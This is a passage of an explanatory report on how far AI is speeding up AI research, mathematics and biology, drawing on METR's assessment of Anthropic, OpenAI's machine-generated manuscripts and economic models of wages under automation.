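The evidence doesn't settle the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The values of 0.3 to 0.7 for labour and capital in general would point to the first row, but buying chips to test ideas may differ from buying machines to replace workers.

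A shortage of chips for training could also limit progress. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that algorithms have improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when a company has enough chips to use them at scale. In the extreme case, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but models would not improve until somebody built a bigger data centre.

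Those who expect faster progress reply that researchers can save computing power by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and thinking harder about which to run, and that AI could do all three well. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic gives this view some support. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power, including the computing power for experiments, would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it wrote that its understanding of these bottlenecks "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in the conclusion. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

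Companies could answer the question more directly by randomly choosing some teams to get extra staff and others to get extra computing power, then comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Computing power isn't fixed in practice, either. Kwa says it roughly triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large, with AI's help accounting for only a factor of two. The growth in computing power would not count towards a self-sustaining acceleration, because it comes from outside the feedback loop between AI and AI research, but the resulting models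 would be just as capable.

### How much faster has Anthropic become?

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress have risen through the year. In April 2026 it said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report as less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi recounts. It then put the figure at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

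On 5 November, METR published its independent assessment, which drew on about 15 staff interviews and on internal data. According to The Indian Express, the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

For its main measurement, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. According to Globaia, scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

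METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI alone had not yet doubled the pace. But Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

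There is good reason to doubt the exact number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI-assisted research may improve models most on those tasks. Infobae also reports METR's own warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the speed-up fell to 1.4. That figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because some of its rapid progress was then catching up. It is too low if the competitors had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, which would have inflated their old scores.

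The evidence for a speedup also depends heavily on unreleased models, whose scores readers can't check. With public models alone, as thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR's own team disagreed to some extent. It is fairly safe to say that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is part of the reason, but the factor of two is an informed judgement about one company.

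METR's result doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because a weaker loop can also make progress faster than it would otherwise be, especially while companies keep adding staff and chips. If the speed-up was a one-time gain from better tools, the pace will stay near its new level, but if the loop is strong enough, the pace will keep rising. One year of data can't distinguish these cases. METR's authors, who reported a doubling, included Cunningham, Whitfill and Rush, two of whom had concluded in September that progress probably wasn't self-sustaining.

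### Forecasts of automated AI research

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards one, but it attaches no probability to this target. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns AI's capability, so it could come true without AI progress speeding up, for example if the system built its successor more slowly than Anthropic's staff do with Claude's help.

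Earlier forecasts of the pace of progress were much more cautious. In METR's August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 8%. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating it. METR's assessment bears on that assumption. In August 2026, even the most bullish of the group's forecasters had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR then reported.

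On 10 November, the project's six authors put METR's estimate into their model. According to Globaia, all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. Such an AI could do all the coding at an AI company and would have research judgement as good as the company's best people. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. These forecasts assume that METR's estimate is right and that nobody deliberately slows down, although Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, with support from several competitors. The authors call their analysis highly preliminary.

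Much of the forecast depends on whether the speed-up is a one-time gain. If today's pace holds, AI will make about two years of progress at the old rate in 2027, whereas the project's model of the loop predicts four to five. Three writers at the publication *Scheme* argue that METR's data are consistent with both possibilities. If the jump came from one larger training run and the true speed-up is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, they expect superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) around 2030 instead of 2027.

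Benjamin Todd gets a similar date to the AI Futures Project by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index. He projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and approach full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 projection is plausible, but the one for full automation is much weaker because Anthropic has not rated any of its work as fully autonomous, so there is no trend to extend.

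At the other end, Ramez Naam argues that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Measured against the 15% threshold, this means each point on the index would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 would have multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.6. Rush's more sceptical reading of the code figures falls within that range. METR's estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast is just above it, though it also reflects newer models. So Naam could be roughly right about the period up to Opus 4.8 but wrong about 2027 if each new point of capability helps research more than the last.

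## How much research in other sciences could AI do?

Most AI research happens on computers, where researchers can often test an idea by running a program. Mathematicians can now check many proofs with software too, but a biologist may need weeks of skilled lab work to find out whether an idea is right. AI's share of research will therefore probably differ a lot between fields, even if scientists in all of them use the same model.

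How much research AI can do in a science probably depends most on how hard it is to check its answers. A model that gives nine wrong answers for every right one is very useful if a computer can throw out the wrong ones, but close to useless if an expert has to spend a week checking each. Experiments are another limit, because AI may plan one in minutes but somebody still has to carry it out and wait for the result. The data AI needs may also not exist yet. AI can already search databases of billions of gene sequences, but data on how a new drug affects people over ten years takes ten years to collect.

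Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* puts the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. AI has affected pure mathematics and theoretical computer science first, while physics has some protection because physicists use experiments to decide between theories. The scale is a reasonable guide to the order in which AI will affect the sciences, but it gives no dates or percentages. The type of work also varies within a field, since a biologist searching a gene database works more like a mathematician than like a biologist running lab experiments.

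### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

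The model has produced claimed results for about 9% of all 4,000 problems, including claimed full solutions to about 6%. About 4% have a machine-checked proof. The 4% figure is the most reliable, but it leaves out correct proofs that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is probably no more than a month or two of a professor's pay.

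Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A later and more famous result shows how far machine checking can go. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it took up 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

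1. Experts had vetted the formal statement to make sure it says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

No person could have read the whole proof in that time. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using software to check software isn't circular. Unlike a language model, Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, and a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language.

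The OpenAI manuscripts had not gone through all of this. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean accepts any valid proof of a formal statement, even if that statement differs slightly from the intended theorem.

The written paper can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the proof in Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

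It is unclear how much of the October release mathematicians have verified since. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%, so either few new ones have appeared or the outlet repeated the October figure. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

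The backlog may not last, because AI has also become much better at translating proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Anthropic said in November the agents could now do it in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

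### Proofs that people don't yet understand

Mathematicians disagree about the value of this work. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard as saying the release began "a new era". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association's members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so its statement may not reflect the views of the wider profession.

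The objection behind that statement is that if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, a correct proof is only part of the work. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said of the Riemann proof that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. This may change, as Defector reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and that some Fields medallists are starting to understand it.

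AI's share of mathematics depends on whether we count theorems or hours of work. AI could soon produce most new theorems, but people may stay busy for years just reading them. A referee who needed a week for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take almost 14 years to finish.

It is also unclear who chose the problems, and OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. If so, AI did more of the research than the release suggests. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge where it is weak.

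Forecasts for individual fields deserve little confidence after this autumn. In November, Alpöge and Claude found a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. A month earlier, Tao did not expect one before 2050, and thought it would need a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory biology is a much harder case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, run partly out of concern that AI could help people misuse biology. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks with no human guidance. Everyone received four hours of training, after which half could use only the internet and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time.

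Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to show that either group did better, and with only nine successes the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

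Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. AI seems to have helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was learning manual technique. The models also gave wrong answers when a task required specific technical choices. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

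The trial measured how much AI helps beginners, not how much of a professional's research AI does. An experienced biologist already has the manual skills and can spot a bad suggestion. The models tested are also well over a year old, and no comparable trial with newer models was known as of early October 2026, so it is unclear whether the result still holds.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

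Some biology research also needs no lab work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of one type of enzyme. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

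A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

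NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the Copenhagen work. It also notes that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Even if Claude found the pattern independently, there is no obvious way to calculate what percentage of the discovery it made. Measured by running time, AI did nearly all the work, since 950 agents running for 21 hours is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years. But Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. If that means three months, or about 500 hours, each human hour corresponds to 40 agent-hours. If the Copenhagen group had published a year earlier, the same search would have counted as a replication, even though AI had done the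 same amount of work.

Published papers rarely show how much AI contributed, either. One indirect sign is the number of references to papers that don't exist, a typical mistake of language models. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The share of papers written with AI's help must be far higher, since authors who check their references can remove the fabricated ones before publication.

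### Why faster discovery could matter more than cheaper production

Economists treat research separately from other work because everyone can use the same idea at once. A robot in a car factory adds to that factory's output, while a better battery design can improve every factory that makes batteries, and later designs can build on it. This is why Jones and Tonetti included research in their growth simulations.

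Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year without AI. In one case, AI makes production 10% more efficient, once. In the other, AI doubles research effort but does not directly change production. The table shows how far productivity rises above the baseline in each case.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production 10% more efficient | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Research doubled, ideas no harder to find | 10% | 34% | No limit |
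| Research doubled, ideas harder to find | 8% | 17% | 26% |

In the last row, we assume that for every 1% rise in productivity, researchers need 3% more effort to keep growth at the same rate. Doubling research then speeds up growth for a few decades, until problems have become so hard that the extra effort is needed just to maintain the original rate. To keep growth permanently higher, AI would have to keep adding research effort at a faster rate, but discoveries outside AI research don't usually improve the AI itself.

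The physical part of research is a bottleneck too. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI removes the one year of analysis at the start, patients get it only 10% sooner. A laboratory that follows up 20 candidates at a time gains little from a list of 3,500, unless AI is good at picking the right 20. Choosing what to test may be AI's most valuable contribution to experimental science for now, because most experiments cost the same whether or not the idea behind them is good.

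## What happens to wages and jobs as AI's share of work grows?

AI can make an economy richer without making its workers richer, because their pay depends on how much employers need them. When AI takes over a task, employers stop paying people to do it, which economists call the displacement effect. But AI also makes production cheaper, so customers can buy more and employers need more people for the tasks AI can't do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks for people raise the demand for labour further.

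Suppose a company pays people $100 to process a batch of invoices. If AI does the batch for $99, workers lose $100 of pay and the company saves only $1. If AI does it for $20, workers lose the same $100, but the saving is $80, and whoever receives it can spend it on other things that people make or do. AI that costs only slightly less than workers is therefore a bigger threat to them as a group than AI that costs far less, at least while there is plenty of other work for them.

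### Who gets the gains by 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate how the gains in their scenarios are split between workers and owners of capital. The split, like the effect on GDP, depends on how readily investors supply capital. In the substantial scenario, the average wage would be 5.5% higher than without AI if investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at an unchanged price. But because capital is slow to adjust, the price of renting it rises by 4.6%, and the wage gain shrinks to 1.9%.

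In the extreme scenario, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because office work becomes cheap and the supply of workers such as electricians and builders then limits output. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. Since GDP is 32% higher, workers as a whole earn almost exactly as much as they would without AI, while owners of capital receive about 80% more.

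The model understates the harm to displaced workers. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, whereas real career changers often lose the value of their experience.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh look further ahead, to an economy where machines can do nearly everything. In their model, machines and people are equally good at the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest. Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, 400 machines and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. While workers are scarcer than machines, their formula for the wage becomes

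wage = (output per worker × share of tasks left to people)²

Automation raises the first term, which is the productivity effect, and lowers the second, which is the displacement effect.

When machines do 60 of the tasks, there are 6.7 machines on each of those tasks and 2.5 workers on each of the other 40. Output per worker is 4, and the wage is (4 × 0.4)², or about 2.6. Both were 1 before automation. When machines do 80 tasks, there are five machines on each of those tasks and five workers on each of the other 20. Workers are then no scarcer than machines, so a worker earns only as much as a machine, and the wage falls back to 1.

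| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker, 400 machines | Wage, 400 machines | Output per worker, 900 machines | Wage, 900 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If the share of tasks that are automated rises from 60% to 80% while the number of machines grows from 400 to 900, the wage rises from 2.6 to 3.2. If the number of machines stays at 400, the wage falls to 1. Wages can therefore collapse long before machines can do every task.

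The fall can also come suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages keep rising until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks and then drop by about 85%. In an economy like that, people would not be able to tell from decades of rising wages that a fall was coming.

If there is no hardest task, wages can rise forever, provided that machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the capital stock can grow by 18% a year in the long run. With that setting and an elasticity of 0.5, their formulas give three outcomes:

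- If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth. At 1% a year, wages grow by 2%.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. At 12% a year, wages grow by 12% and output by 18%.
- Above 18%, automation outruns capital and wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh write that the labour share approaches one in the middle range. This looks like a slip, since their growth rates imply that it approaches zero.

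Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year between 1950 and 2023, far below either threshold. But no large economy has come close to growing its capital by 18% a year. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%.

If there is a hardest task and machines learn to do it, wages collapse until a worker earns what a machine earns, however much people save and invest. In the simulations, that is a little over a third of the starting wage, and output then grows by 18% a year while the wage stays flat. In the scenario where machines can do everything after five years, wages collapse after about three. In the scenario with a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks, wages also collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

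In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then eventually fall even if there are always some tasks that only humans can do, because the fixed input limits how much capital is worth building. If a tenth of income goes to that input, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another extension, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of the most skilled may earn ever more while automation devalues most people's work.

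### Restrepo's economy after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will become able to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He then asks which work people would still do and what it would pay.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the economy gets more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds. He suggests that supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

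AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose people ran the power stations and computers did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, power would limit output, and the pay of the people producing it would keep rising. At some point they would cost more than the computing power needed to replace them, and firms would switch to computers. People may keep some supplementary work because its price never rises enough to make replacing them worthwhile.

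In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before full automation, more computers made people more productive. Now the two simply add up, so output grows with Q, and workers earn A × H in total, however large Q becomes. If Q grows from 1 times H to 99 times H, output rises 50-fold, wages stay the same and the labour share falls from 50% to 1%.

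Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, four billion workers' brains would perform 4 × 10²⁵, or 40,000 times as many as today's computers. If computing power tripled each year, it would reach that level in about ten years. By his formula, the labour share in a fully automated economy would then be at most half, and it would keep falling.

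Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, which corresponds to the top row of the table above. The wage there is 1, the same as under full automation. Workers who start from the 60% row, where machines already make them more productive, can still lose more than half their pay.

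The effect on wages and jobs also depends on what limits the pace of automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing power, total wages rise smoothly and people move gradually to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay in one occupation, while workers whose tasks AI still can't do temporarily earn a large premium.

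### Work that people value because a person does it

Restrepo's conclusion depends most on the assumption that computing power can replace human labor in any work at a finite cost. He defends it for therapy and medicine by asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when they could have a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best. Most parents would probably choose the better treatment for a sick child. The argument is weaker when the person is part of what the customer is buying, since even a perfect robot violinist can't replace the performer if the audience came to see a human play.

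Restrepo expects such work, including live performance and hospitality, to stay human, but thinks pay for it will stop growing. Whether he is right depends on what people buy as they get richer. If they always spend 5% of their income on work they want a person to do, the labour share can't fall below 5%, and once it reaches that floor, wages grow as fast as output. Workers now receive about 60% of income, so even at a 5% share their total pay would be back at today's level once output had grown twelvefold. If people instead want only a fixed number of concerts and waiters, Restrepo's result holds.

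Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. Jones and Tonetti's 3% of tasks that are never automated would have a similar effect. Nobody has good evidence on how much people would pay for human work when a machine does it equally well for less money, because few such cases exist yet.

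Restrepo's other main assumption, that computing power grows without limit, is also open to doubt. He concedes that his guarantee for workers fails if they have to compete with AI for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In Korinek and Suh's more pessimistic version, which has fixed inputs, output and wages both stagnate.

### What has happened to young workers

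The best-known evidence of job losses concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

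Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing existing ones, and base pay hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, which is some reason to suspect AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that estimates accounting for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

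The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes it harder to supervise and train beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predict a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI shrinks, often until it is indistinguishable from zero.

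The timing also suggests a cause other than AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports that the New York Fed found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

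Still, remote work doesn't explain everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after they account for it. They also say that young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't a correction. Lambert and Schindler measure the split between junior and senior people among new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count how many young people have jobs, using data that run half a year longer. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work and AI may both be causes, because remote work broke junior jobs into pieces that AI could then do. Remote work probably explains much of the decline up to 2025, but it is a less convincing reason for the gap to keep widening in 2026.

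Whatever the cause, the harm to recent graduates' job prospects has been limited so far. *The job market for recent college graduates* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports unemployment of a little over 5% among recent graduates and finds no "job apocalypse", although the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be widening.

### Why the data can't yet test the theories

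The long-run theories make nearly the same predictions for today. In the table above, the economies with 400 and 900 machines have similar wages when machines do 40% of the tasks and very different wages when they do 80%. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about their scenarios, where almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. So small effects on the labour market could mean either that AI will change little or that an extreme change has just begun.

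Studies of young workers also compare one group with another, whereas the theories are about everyone's wages. If AI raised demand for nurses and lowered it for junior programmers, the gap between them would grow whether the average wage rose or fell. Both theories assume that people who lose one task find another and that wages adjust. In the payroll data, employers are hiring less while pay stays the same, a sign that the economy hasn't finished adjusting.

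*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and examines how employment in US industries changed after 1978 at existing and new firms. If AI follows that pattern, early data will make its effect on workers look worse than it turns out to be.

Labour's share of income would be a better early test than the number of young programmers. A sharp fall in that share, together with rising returns to capital and stalling wages in work only people can do, would suggest that automation is advancing faster than capital is accumulating.

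### Income, ownership and tax

Restrepo sees a case for helping displaced workers through retraining or insurance against lost income, as do Korinek and colleagues. Retraining makes sense if wages elsewhere are rising, as in the extreme scenario, but much less if AI soon takes over the new occupation too. The main difficulty with insurance is deciding who qualifies. If economists with hundreds of millions of hiring records can't agree on whether AI or remote work reduced junior hiring, an insurer will struggle to determine why one person lost a job.

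A universal income avoids that question by paying everyone. Restrepo mentions it as a way to share the gains when most income goes to the owners of computing power. The main objection is the cost if those gains don't arrive. A payment worth 10% of GDP would be affordable in the extreme scenario, where AI makes the economy 32% larger. In the modest scenario, AI adds only 1.6%, so most of the money would have to come out of other people's incomes.

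Restrepo's alternative is to treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. But unlike land, chips require continued investment because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If private investors can't keep the returns, the public will have to fund that investment and carry the risk. Also, Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns only until there is enough of it, and then to become an ordinary kind of capital. A public fund that owned a broad mix of companies would be less exposed to that decline.

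Governments that rely on taxing wages would need another source of revenue as the labour share fell. The obvious choice is to tax capital, or computing power in particular, but this could hurt the workers it is meant to help, because while people still do some of the essential tasks, their wages depend on having plenty of machines to work with. In the table, when machines can do 80% of tasks, going from 900 machines to 400 cuts the wage from 3.2 to 1. This objection no longer applies once machines can do everything, because extra capital then stops raising wages.

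A tax on land and minerals wouldn't reduce their supply, but it may not raise enough. In Korinek and Suh's example, these inputs account for a tenth of all income, so even a 100% tax on that income would raise only 10% of output.

Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could bring workers significant gains if full automation is coming, but that the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output. A country that slowed automation alone would also fall further behind its competitors every year.

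## How much safety research could AI do, and what would be left to people?

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't. Much of it is alignment research, which deals with what a system tries to do rather than how well it does it. Few people do safety research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many in 2025. If AI comes to do most of the research that makes AI more capable, several hundred people couldn't keep up on their own, so AI would have to do most of the safety research too.

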